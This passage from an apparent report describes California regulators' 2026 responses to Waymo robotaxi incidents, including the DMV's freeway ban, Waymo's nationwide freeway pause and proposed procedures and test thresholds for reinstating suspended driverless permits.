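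A news report carried by LexisNexis said that both state regulators were looking into the incident and that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was drafting standards for remote drivers. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rule-making. In July 2026, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A month later, the commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

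In November 2026, the California DMV chose a narrower response than full withdrawal and barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The legal ground was an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US, which had been part of its service in five of 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The fallback for this restriction is simple because the cars can take other roads.

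California is also considering how suspended companies should return to service. The utilities commission asked whether its staff should be able to reinstate certain permits once the DMV has reinstated its own and the company has shown how it resolved the problem. For fully driverless services, it asked whether to require a formal filing. Waymo replied that staff should handle reinstatement unless unique circumstances require the commission's attention. Either procedure could work, but a test of the fix is stronger evidence than a company's account of it. After a power cut like San Francisco's, a recovery threshold might require remote staff to answer 99% of requests within a minute during a simulated citywide failure, with as many cars as the company plans to operate.
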